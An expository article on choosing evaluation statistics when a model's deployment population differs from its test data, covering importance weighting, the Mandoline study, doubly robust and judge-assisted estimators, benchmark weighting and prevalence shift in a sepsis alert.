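# Choosing evaluation statistics when deployment differs from the test

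## What a test score estimates when deployment differs

Developers evaluate a machine-learning model by running it on examples with known correct answers and averaging the results. They use the average to estimate how well the model will work in deployment. However, users' inputs rarely have the same mix as the test examples, and sometimes the correct answers change as well. Statisticians call such a difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. When it occurs, an average that is accurate for the test can misrepresent performance in deployment, and can even rank the worse of two models first.

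The test distribution, P, is the population from which the evaluators drew their labelled examples. The deployment distribution, Q, is the population of inputs the model receives in use, paired with their outcomes. An outcome is the correct answer for an input, such as the disease causing a patient's symptoms.

### Estimand, estimator and statistic

An estimand is the quantity one wants to know, such as a model's mean accuracy under Q. An estimator is a rule for estimating that quantity from data. A summary statistic is the single number that an evaluator reports from many test results, such as a mean, a minimum or a quantile. The same statistic can estimate one estimand well and another poorly, so a score is hard to interpret without a stated estimand.

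In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow an approach from international guidelines for clinical trials. They ask evaluators to specify four things before choosing an estimator: the metric, the population, how the data are acquired (including how missing or inconsistent labels are handled), and how the results are aggregated. "Accuracy on the benchmark" specifies the metric and the aggregation but leaves the population vague.

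It can be unclear what a test score estimates even when deployment matches the test. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which covers the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates are usually similar, but their uncertainty differs because generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included. Some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is still accuracy under P, the test distribution. Accuracy under Q, the deployment distribution, is a separate estimand, and a confidence interval around the test mean doesn't account for the difference between P and Q.

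An estimator can also fail when the estimand is right. In one experiment, Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew 2,000 training examples from 20,640 California census areas and fitted a linear model and a decision tree to predict house values. They compared the two models by cross-validation, which tests a model on examples left out of its training. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but in 75.3% of the replications they ranked the worse model first, which the paper calls a rank reversal. The sample and target populations were the same, so a shift between them can't explain the reversals.

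### When the plain test mean is enough

Write loss(x, y) for the cost of the model's error on input x when the correct outcome is y. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, mean loss is simply one minus accuracy. With p(x, y) and q(x, y) for the frequency of each input–outcome pair in the test population and in deployment, the two mean losses are

L(P) = Σ p(x, y) · loss(x, y)

L(Q) = Σ q(x, y) · loss(x, y)

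where the sums run over all possible pairs (for continuous inputs, integrals replace them). The plain test mean averages the loss over n examples from P. Its expected value is L(P) for any n, as *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) sets out for a fixed model and examples from a single distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which treats benchmarks as measuring instruments, likewise describes the standard inference from a score as one about randomly sampled, unseen data. Subtracting one line from the other gives the error that remains when someone reads the test mean as a statement about deployment:

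L(Q) − L(P) = Σ [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] · loss(x, y)

This difference is zero if P and Q are the same, or if the changes in frequency do not affect the mean loss. The mean loss stays the same when the model does equally well on everything that became more or less common, or when the effects of the increases and decreases cancel. For example, a model with 85% accuracy on every kind of input keeps that accuracy however the mix changes. The difference does not depend on the number of test examples, so a larger test brings the estimate closer to L(P) but does not change the gap between L(P) and L(Q).

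### Two models and three slices

Suppose we are comparing two models and every input belongs to one of three slices, A, B or C. Suppose also that the test is large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

| | Share of test | Share of deployment | Model 1 accuracy | Model 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 70% | 40% | 95% | 88% |
| Slice B | 20% | 30% | 80% | 84% |
| Slice C | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
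| Test mean | | | **87.5%** | 85.9% |
| Deployment-weighted mean | | | 77.0% | **82.9%** |
| Worst slice | | | 50% | **75%** |

The test mean for model 1 is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 87.5, which is 1.6 points ahead of model 2. Weighting the same accuracies by the deployment shares gives 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 77.0, which is 5.9 points behind model 2. Model 2 also leads by 25 points on the worst slice. Every number in the table is correct, but the three bottom rows disagree because they measure different things. Model 1 leads on the test mean because slice A makes up a large share of the test.

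Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes measuring how fragile a model's lead is by the smallest change in the mix that erases it. Here, moving only 5 percentage points of the test from slice A to slice C, which makes the mix 65, 20 and 15%, brings both models to 85.25%.

Rankings on real leaderboards flip less readily than in this example, which was built with a large gap on slice C. Huang examined the ten highest-scoring submissions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, using 95% intervals and treating differences below 2 points as negligible. Of the 45 pairs, 5 had a stable winner, only 1 depended on the task mix, and the other 39 were too close to identify a winner. When the top submissions are nearly equal, imprecision is often a bigger problem than the task mix. The mix matters most when models have different strengths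 and the slices where they differ become much more common or much rarer.

### What changes and what stays the same

The deployment-weighted mean in the table rests on an assumption: each model's accuracy within a slice is the same in deployment as in the test. Every method that carries test results over to deployment needs some assumption of this sort, and the usual ones come from splitting the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lays out, one can split it in two equivalent ways:

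p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The first product is the frequency of the input times the chance of the outcome given that input. The second is the frequency of the outcome times the chance of the input given that outcome. Each common kind of shift changes some of these factors and may leave another fixed. The everyday cases below come from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning.

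| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y given x) | A classifier of cats and dogs trained on photographs receives cartoons; a cat is still a cat |
| Label shift | p(y), the frequency of outcomes | p(x given y) | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms are the same as before |
| Conditional shift (concept shift) | p(y given x), the relation itself | Nothing that can be relied on in general | The correct name for the same soft drink differs between regions of the United States |

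Covariate shift and label shift usually exclude each other. For example, if 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients cough, the probability that a coughing patient has flu is 31% in a season when one patient in ten has flu, and 80% in a season when half do. The symptoms of flu are the same in both seasons, but the probability of the outcome given the input changes, so anyone who assumed covariate shift would wrongly keep using 31% in the second season.

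An analyst cannot always tell from the data which assumption holds. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case: if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, unlabelled pictures from deployment would not reveal the change. The textbook advises thinking about causes. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

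Real shifts need not be covariate shift or label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls these arguably the most popular assumptions, partly because they make computation manageable, and reports criticism that neither is sufficient for common tasks. The paper studies a wider class that contains both, in which the ratio of q(x, y) to p(x, y) is the product of one factor for the input and one for the outcome. Assuming only this wider class is more plausible, but it leaves more to determine from the data.

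### Overlap, and quantities the data only bound

Even a correct assumption about what stays fixed doesn't help with cases that the test could never have contained. Overlap requires that anything that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test data, so p must be above zero wherever q is. Comparing several models needs results from each model in every slice that matters.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that broke this condition without noticing. It was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men, and it used university students as its healthy group because blood from healthy older men was hard to get. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. The data included no healthy older men, whom a clinic would most need to tell apart from the sick, and reweighting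 the students could not have made up for their absence.

Without overlap, the data often only bound the estimand, which statisticians call partial identification. Suppose the test had contained no examples from slice C, but the deployment shares were still 40, 30 and 30%. Slices A and B contribute 62.0 points to model 1's deployment accuracy, and slice C adds between 0 and 30, so the accuracy lies between 62.0 and 92.0%. For model 2 the range is 60.4 to 90.4%. Unlike confidence intervals, these ranges would not narrow with more examples from A and B, because the uncertainty comes from the unobserved slice.

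An analyst can narrow a range by adding assumptions. For example, assuming that model 1 gets between 40 and 60% of slice C right shrinks its range to 74–80%, but the narrower range is only as reliable as the analyst's judgement about slice C.

A bound may still be enough to make a decision. If all three slices of the original test are measured but nobody knows the deployment shares, model 1's accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 95%, and model 2's from 75 to 88%. The lower end of each range is that model's score on its worst slice. Worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among a list of named groups) is therefore a lower bound on overall accuracy for any mix of those groups, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same in deployment. If a hospital or bank needs at least 70% accuracy, model 2 qualifies whatever the mix.

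### How far real prompts move

Shifts of this kind are easy to find in current use of language models. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied them in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI models. They kept 479,000 opening prompts classified as English, with the models' replies, from April 2023 to May 2024.

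They divided the prompts by time, user group and region. The time split had twelve periods of equal size. Users were grouped by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, and the regions were nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 192 pairings of a training set with evaluation prompts from a later period, another group or another place. They measured the shift with several scores, including MAUVE, which converts texts into numerical vectors and compares how two collections of them are distributed. Its value is near 1 when the collections are alike and near 0 when they are very different.

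To measure performance, the study fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each training set. It compared each fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the evaluation period or came from the same group or place as the evaluation prompts. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better answer.

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
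|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Between regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random pairs, for comparison | 0.96 | | | |

Prompts clearly shifted on all three axes. On the time axis, both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the lag between training and evaluation. The performance figures are loss rates in head-to-head comparisons, so the study's headline "73% average loss" is the average of three such rates and does not mean that quality fell by 73%. For the shift over time, 44% of comparisons were losses and 37% were wins, which is a modest disadvantage.

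The measured size of a shift is also a poor guide to which kind of shift does more harm. Prompts were slightly more similar between user groups than between time periods (0.61 against 0.54), yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. This is likely because the model and its oracle both trained on the earlier months in the time comparison, whereas in the user-group comparison they trained on data from different people. The replies in WildChat also come from several OpenAI models, so the groups' training data may differ in its replies as well as its prompts. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the prompts are to the fine-tuned model, stayed close to its value for random pairs, so the measured amount of shift also depends on the metric.

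Seegmiller and Preum compared fine-tuning prompts with later prompts, not a benchmark with deployment. Their results are good evidence that the population of prompts differs by period, user and place. They do not measure the error in any particular test score, and models of this size, with data ending in May 2024, are a weak basis for estimating that error for the strongest systems of 2026.

### Choosing the number to report

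Which statistic to report depends on what the evaluators know about the deployment distribution Q, what they assume is unchanged between the test distribution P and Q, and what decision the statistic will inform. If they know each slice's share of deployment and accuracy within slices is stable, they can give each test example an importance weight (how many times more frequent its kind is in deployment than in the test) and report the weighted accuracies, 77.0% and 82.9%. If accuracy within slices is stable but the shares are unknown, it is safer to report accuracy on the worst slice. If accuracy within slices may change, neither statistic is a reliable guide to accuracy in deployment.

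Models with equal test scores can call for different decisions. A third model with 87.5% accuracy on every slice would have the same test mean as model 1, but it would score 87.5% in deployment, where model 1 scores 77.0%. A buyer who requires 80% in deployment should accept the third model and reject model 1, but could not distinguish them from the test mean alone. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives the general condition that evidence supports a decision only if all candidates with the same evidence call for the same action.

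In a test on JARVIS, a materials-science benchmark, the evidence was a predicted formation energy, but the decision depended on a different property, the band gap. Deciding from the benchmark evidence alone gave wrong answers for 20.3% of candidates. A more cautious rule cut the errors to 0.128%, but it decided only 2.46% of candidates from the benchmark evidence and sent the rest for direct measurement of the band gap.

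## Reweighting test data to match deployment: the Mandoline study

Evaluators who know how the mix of inputs differs in deployment can correct the test mean by reweighting the examples, as in the three-slice table. Pollsters do the same when their respondents are older than the electorate. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to machine-learning models whose inputs, such as photographs and sentences, are too complicated to weight directly.

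### Turning one average into another

The method rests on a short identity. Take the mean loss in deployment, and multiply and divide each term by p(x, y):

L(Q) = Σ q(x, y) · loss(x, y) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · loss(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over the test population, and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight. Under covariate shift the factor p(y | x) cancels, which leaves w(x) = q(x) / p(x). Evaluators can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment inputs, without knowing any of the correct answers. With n labelled test examples, the importance-weighted mean is

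(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · lossᵢ

The weights average 1 over the whole test population, but usually not in a particular sample. In the three-slice example, the weights are 0.57 for slice A (40% of deployment divided by 70% of the test), 1.5 for B and 3 for C. Suppose a sample of 1,000 happens to contain 680, 190 and 130 examples from the slices instead of 700, 200 and 100. The weights then add up to 1,064, and a model with no errors would get an accuracy of 106.4%. The self-normalised form avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

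Σ w(xᵢ) · lossᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

This version has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, but its estimate always stays within the range of the observed losses. It also works when the weights are correct only up to a constant factor.

Survey statisticians were the first to reweight a sample to match a population. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson proposed weighting each sampled unit by the inverse of its chance of selection. In post-stratification, the pollster divides respondents into groups after the survey and weights each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If young people are 10% of respondents and 20% of voters, each young respondent counts twice. The deployment-weighted accuracies of 77.0% and 82.9% in the three-slice example are post-stratified means.

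Hidetoshi Shimodaira brought the density ratio into predictive modelling in a 2000 paper on inference under covariate shift. He used it to fit models, multiplying each training example's log-likelihood by q(x) / p(x). He showed that this weighting is the best in large samples when no model in the chosen family is exactly right. Using the same ratio to score a finished model is simpler.

### What the weights assume

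In practice, evaluators weight on a few variables, such as topic or language, rather than the whole input. For this to work, accuracy at each value of those variables has to be the same in the test and in deployment, as it was within the three slices. An omitted variable can break this assumption, for example by making the questions in slice C harder in deployment.

Overlap has to hold for the chosen variables too, and the weights have to be correct. If the true deployment shares are 50, 30 and 20% but the evaluators believe they are 40, 30 and 30%, they will report an accuracy of 77.0% for model 1 when its real accuracy is 81.5%.

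Unlabelled deployment data can reveal wrong shares and missing slices, but checking accuracy within slices takes at least some labelled examples from deployment.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few examples account for much of the total. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

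For 1,000 test examples in the original 70, 20 and 10% mix, the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 700 × 0.57² + 200 × 1.5² + 100 × 3², or about 1,579 with unrounded weights. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,579, or about 633. If slice C made up only 1% of the test (with A at 79%), each of its examples would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 104.

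The formula for effective sample size treats every example as equally noisy, which is often too optimistic. Model 1 gets half of slice C right, so its results vary much more there than on slice A, where it is nearly always right. With the slice counts held fixed, weighting raises the standard error of model 1's accuracy from 0.95 to 1.75 points, whereas a drop from 1,000 to 633 examples would imply only 1.2. The effective sample size also doesn't measure bias, and it can be high even when the weights are wrong. Giving every example a weight of 1 produces the maximum effective sample size, 1,000, but leaves the test mean uncorrected.

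### Why weights on raw inputs fail

Computing weights from the whole input avoids having to choose variables. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs. If the two collections are the same size and the classifier gives an input odds of 3 to 1 of coming from deployment, the input's weight is 3.

With thousands of features, a classifier can usually find something that separates the two collections, whether or not that feature affects the model's accuracy. For example, a new camera might print the date on every deployment photograph, while few test photographs have one. Those few would get very large weights and the rest almost no weight, even if the date makes no difference to the model. If no test photograph had a date, the collections would have no overlap because of an irrelevant detail.

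Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with 1,000 test points and 10,000 deployment points. Only one yes-or-no property had shifted, and that shift moved the average outcome from about 0.59 in the test to 0.42 in deployment. They then added random features unrelated to the outcome. Classifier weights worked well with a few of these features, but the error rose rapidly once there were about as many features as test points, and eventually matched or exceeded the error from not adjusting at all. Weighting on the one relevant property left an error of about 6% of the original gap.

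Evaluators can cap the largest weights, which reduces noise but adds some bias. However, a cap doesn't help the classifier distinguish relevant differences from irrelevant ones.

### How Mandoline works

Mandoline relies on the user to name the relevant differences. The user writes slicing functions, which are short rules that return yes or no for an input. A rule for film reviews might check for the word "not" as a rough sign of negation. Existing metadata, such as a label marking a photograph as blurry, can also serve as a slice. The method needs labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data, and it computes the weights from the slices alone.

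The simplest approach would be to count how often each combination of answers occurs in the two collections and divide. With k slices there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so eight slices give 256, many of them rare. Mandoline instead assumes that the weights have the form

w(g) = exp(δ · φ(g)) / Z

Here g is the list of answers for an input, coded +1 or −1. φ(g) contains those answers and the products of any pairs that the user marks as related, δ has one coefficient for each entry, and Z makes the weights average 1 over the test data. Eight slices with four related pairs need only 12 coefficients. The method picks the δ that maximises

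(deployment mean of δ · φ(g)) − log(test mean of exp(δ · φ(g)))

Mandoline's weights make the test distribution of slices as close as possible to the deployment distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the optimal weights, every slice and every related pair of slices is as frequent in the test data as in deployment. Pollsters use a similar procedure, called raking, when they know the population totals for age and for region but not for each combination of the two. Chen and colleagues fit the weights on half of the labelled data and compute the weighted accuracy on the other half.

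Slicing functions make mistakes. For example, a rule that looks for "man" or "men" will miss a comment about somebody's brother. Users can therefore state how reliable each rule is, such as that 90% of flagged comments and 5% of unflagged ones mention men. The fit then averages over the possible true answers, weighted by these probabilities. In simulations, the correction helped when a rule was moderately accurate. It made little difference when the rule was nearly perfect, and none when the rule was unrelated to the property.

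The theoretical error bound has one term for relevant shifts that the slices miss, one for wrong reliability figures, and one for sampling noise, which is the only term that shrinks with more data.

### What the tests found

For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the team trained networks to classify faces as male or female. They arranged the data so that 1% of the validation images and 30% of the target images were blurry. CivilComments contains online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities. The team changed how often these identities occurred.

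The other main test used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task was to estimate the accuracy of eight published models on MNLI, a dataset that covers many genres, using their labelled results on SNLI, a single-genre dataset. The slices were based on which answer the model gave and how uncertain it was.

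The baselines were the unadjusted accuracy and three weighting methods that use a neural network's features: classifier weights, kernel mean matching (which matches averages of the features) and uLSIF (which fits the density ratio by least squares). The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Test | Unadjusted | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | uLSIF | Mandoline |
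|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | **0.16** |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | **0.03** | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, three answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | **3.6** |
| SNLI to MNLI, two answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | **1.6** |

CelebA was an easy case because the team deliberately changed only blur, and the metadata recorded it. The ResNet-50 networks classified about 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones correctly. Weighting those figures 70–30 gives 95.6%, the actual target accuracy. Blurry images needed a weight of about 30, which cut the effective sample size to roughly a tenth of the validation set, still thousands of images. On CivilComments, classifier weights based on the raw features did better than Mandoline, so they don't always fail. Mandoline's error there was 0.10 points, and replacing the identity labels with keyword rules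 barely changed it.

Simple counting did about as well as the full method. On CelebA the two are mathematically the same. On CivilComments counting had an average error of about 0.09 points, and on MNLI its largest errors were the same as Mandoline's. The team left the noise correction off in all three tests, so the evidence for it comes from simulations. The improvement on real data came mainly from the choice of slices. The full method's more elaborate fit should matter more when many slices overlap and each combination has few examples.

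Mandoline can miss much of a change in accuracy even with a reasonable set of slices, as it did on MNLI. It moved the estimate in the right direction for seven of the eight models, but often not far enough. For the five models whose accuracy changed by more than 5 points, it recovered 17 to 61% of the change. The accuracy of a BERT model trained on SNLI fell from 89.5% to 73.9%, but Mandoline estimated 79.9%. This estimate ranked the model fourth of the eight on three-answer accuracy, when it was actually last. The ranking on two-answer accuracy was much better, with mistakes only among the three strongest models.

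Mandoline did worst on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. For example, "The lawyer saw the doctor" uses the same words as "The doctor saw the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. The second sentence did not follow in only 1.7% of SNLI pairs with this kind of overlap, compared with half of HANS. With a single slice for shared words, the estimate was off by 16.9 points, because the pairs inside the slice differed between the two datasets. Adding slices for negation, word order, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error in steps to 5.9 points.

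Classifier weights did much better on HANS, with an error of 1.2 points, and adding the classifier's output as another slice reduced Mandoline's error to 0.6 points. But the test data included 300 labelled HANS examples, which the classifier learned to identify perfectly, so the weighted mean was close to the accuracy on those 300 examples. This is a good way to estimate accuracy, but it requires labels from deployment.

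In a last set of tests, the team applied three sentiment classifiers from film reviews to other texts and estimated their accuracy using only the uncertainty slices. The estimates were off by an average of 0.2 points for Amazon reviews and 4.7 points for tweets, where accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. The tweet estimates were still useful because the drop was so large, but an evaluator without target labels could not have known which of the two errors to expect.

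### Combining weights with a prediction

Weighting ignores what the evaluators may know about which inputs are difficult. Suppose they also have a function m(x) that predicts the model's loss on an input. They could average m(x) over unlabelled deployment inputs, but a poor prediction would give a poor estimate. The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted correction from the labelled test examples:

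(deployment mean of m(x)) + (test mean of w(x) · [loss − m(x)])

If the predictions are right, the residuals in the second term average zero at every x, so wrong weights do no harm on average. If the weights are right, the second term estimates the average prediction error in deployment and cancels the mistake in the first. Writing μ(x) for the true mean loss at x, and ŵ(x) for the weight actually used, the remaining bias is

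test-population mean of [ŵ(x) − w(x)] · [μ(x) − m(x)]

which is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. The same algebra works for accuracy. Suppose someone predicts that model 1 gets 90, 80 and 70% of slices A, B and C right, when the truth is 95, 80 and 50%. The predicted deployment accuracy is 81.0%. With correct weights, the residuals contribute 0.4 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.0 points, which restores the true 77.0%. If every weight is wrongly set to 1, the residuals contribute 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +1.5 points and the estimate becomes 82.5%, which is worse than the prediction alone.

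The estimator grew out of work on missing data by James Robins and colleagues in the 1990s, and statisticians in that field call it augmented inverse-probability weighting. It is most attractive when evaluators have some confidence in both the weights and the predictions but don't fully trust either. It doesn't protect against an omitted variable, which can make both wrong.

### Scarce labels and cheap judge scores

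The models in the Mandoline tests chose from a short list of answers, and thousands of examples already had labels. Grading a language model's free-form answers can require an expert, so a shortage of labels may be a bigger problem than noisy weights. Another language model can score many answers cheaply, but its scores may be biased.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine the two kinds of data in a method called LACE. An evaluator collects cheap signals for every question in a benchmark and reliable labels for a random subset. The signals can include judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers, the model's stated confidence and disagreement between judge prompts. The deployment-weighted form of the estimator is

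(labelled mean of correctness) − β · [(labelled mean of signals) − (full-pool mean of signals)]

where every mean uses self-normalised deployment weights. Suppose the weighted accuracy on the labelled questions is 80%, and the judge's mean score is 0.75 on those questions but 0.70 on the full pool. The labelled questions were probably a little easier than the rest. With β = 0.8, the adjustment lowers the estimate by 4 points to 76%. A judge that is too generous by the same amount everywhere does no damage, since its bias appears in both means and cancels. The method estimates β from the labelled questions, and a judge unrelated to correctness gets a coefficient near zero.

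This estimate resembles the doubly robust formula but does not offer the same protection. In LACE, the labelled questions and the full pool both come from the benchmark, so the correction reduces the noise from few labels. If the deployment weights are wrong, both parts of the estimate have the wrong target. The theory for this form assumes the weights are known and bounded, and that correctness and the cheap signals keep the same relation to the weighting variable in deployment.

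Zhang and colleagues derive the deployment-weighted form but don't test it separately. Their main tests concern the unweighted profile, a model's accuracy at each level of a variable such as difficulty or question length. They used eight benchmarks with 500 questions each, three models, and 50, 100 or 200 labels. LACE reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 5.5 on average compared with using labels alone, and it came first in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and label count. The best alternative, a prediction fitted to all the proxy signals, reduced the error by a factor of 2.6. Adding a doubly-robust-style correction to that prediction lowered the factor to 1.25, probably because residuals from so few labels are noisy.

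The factor of 5.5 describes how close the estimates came to the profile with all 500 questions labelled. Unlike NIST's generalized accuracy, it leaves out the uncertainty about which questions entered the benchmark. Even with perfect judges, the gain for the wider population of questions cannot exceed the total number of questions divided by the number labelled, which is 2.5 with 200 labels out of 500. LACE therefore looks like a good way to reduce grading, but its results don't yet show how well it estimates accuracy under a different deployment mix.

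### Weights chosen by hand

Many evaluations of language models have no deployment data for estimating weights, so researchers choose the weights themselves. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) compared seven open models on four benchmarks, using three kinds of prompt. They gave 40% of the weight to GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 30% to easier problems from the MATH competition dataset, 20% to ARC-Challenge (science questions) and 10% to TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They present the weighted result as an illustrative summary and also tried five other sets of weights.

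The two leading configurations were Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without worked examples in the prompt, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B with them.

| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | **79.4%** | 75.2% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | **94.5%** | 89.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.8% | **71.4%** |
| Stated weights | **77.6%** | 75.8% |
| Equal weights | 76.3% | 76.3% |

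The larger model won under the stated weights and under those that favoured GSM8K, MATH or ARC-Challenge. Manik and Wang list the smaller model as the winner under equal weights and under weights that favoured TruthfulQA. The equal-weight result is a tie, since each configuration answered 726 of the 952 questions correctly, though the smaller model led by 0.2 points in a larger sample. Raising TruthfulQA's weight from 10% to about 24%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would erase the larger model's lead. A buyer may find this threshold more useful than the ranking, because it is easier to judge whether truthfulness questions make up more than a quarter of the work than to specify all four weights exactly.

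The 1.8-point lead under the stated weights could also be due to sampling error. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.21 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.85 after). The larger model led in 926 of 1,000 subsets drawn from the larger sample, but this figure overstates how certain the lead is because the subsets shared many questions and always included the same MATH questions.

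The TruthfulQA scores also partly measure whether a model's output fits the required format. The larger model gave no readable answer to 28% of the questions under this prompt, compared with 4% for the smaller one. In the original version of the data, the correct answer was always option A, and no choice of task weights could have corrected the resulting scores. A third model, Phi-4-Reasoning, scored between 99 and 100% on that version. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options, it scored at most 10%, mostly because it gave no readable answer.

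## Prevalence changes: a sepsis alert in a new hospital

Importance weights can also correct for label shift, a change in how common each outcome is. When a hospital adopts a diagnostic model from elsewhere, the disease may be much rarer or more common among its own patients. Only some of the statistics from the original test will still apply at the new hospital.

Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Epic built the model with data from three health organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than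 a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent validation at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by combining the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with a second rule, which required a diagnostic code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, their figures give these counts:

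| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It classified 79.6% of hospitalisations correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would have classified 93.4% correctly. Only 183 of the patients whose sepsis it detected had not received timely antibiotics.

### Which statistics depend on prevalence

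Under pure label shift, only the proportions of patients with and without sepsis change, so the distribution of model scores within each group stays the same. At a fixed alert threshold, sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert) and specificity (the share of other patients who don't trigger one) therefore don't change, and neither does their average, balanced accuracy. The AUC also stays the same because it measures how often a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, regardless of how large the groups are.

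Statistics that mix the two groups do change. Writing π for prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease,

accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity

positive predictive value = π · sensitivity / [π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)]

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, so it also changes with prevalence. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its developers tested it on equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis. A hospital then uses it where 7% of patients have sepsis.

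| | Test, 50% prevalence | Hospital, 7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 88.9% | 37.6% |
| F1 | 84.2% | 51.1% |
| Patients with an alert | 45.0% | 14.9% |

Accuracy rises because the model does better on patients without sepsis, who now make up most of the total. But the alerts become much less reliable. Of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis. The model flags 56 of them, but it also flags 93 of the other 930. Nurses who expected nine alerts in ten to be right would find that most are false.

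Developers can therefore report sensitivity and specificity, which should carry over under label shift. Ward staff need the predictive value, which the hospital has to recalculate using its own sepsis prevalence.

### Estimating prevalence without new labels

A new hospital may not know its prevalence, since confirming sepsis takes time and often a review of records. Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola proposed a way around this in 2018, called black-box shift estimation. It needs only the model's predictions in deployment and works without access to the model's internals:

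1. On labelled test data, build the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each prediction for each true outcome. In the example, it alerts for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without.
2. In deployment, count how often the model gives each prediction. Here 14.9% of patients trigger an alert.
3. Find the prevalence that would produce this rate.

With two outcomes, the last step takes one equation:

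alert rate = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)

which rearranges to

π = [alert rate − (1 − specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (14.9 − 10) / 70, or 7%. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since the 1970s to correct disease rates estimated from imperfect screening tests.

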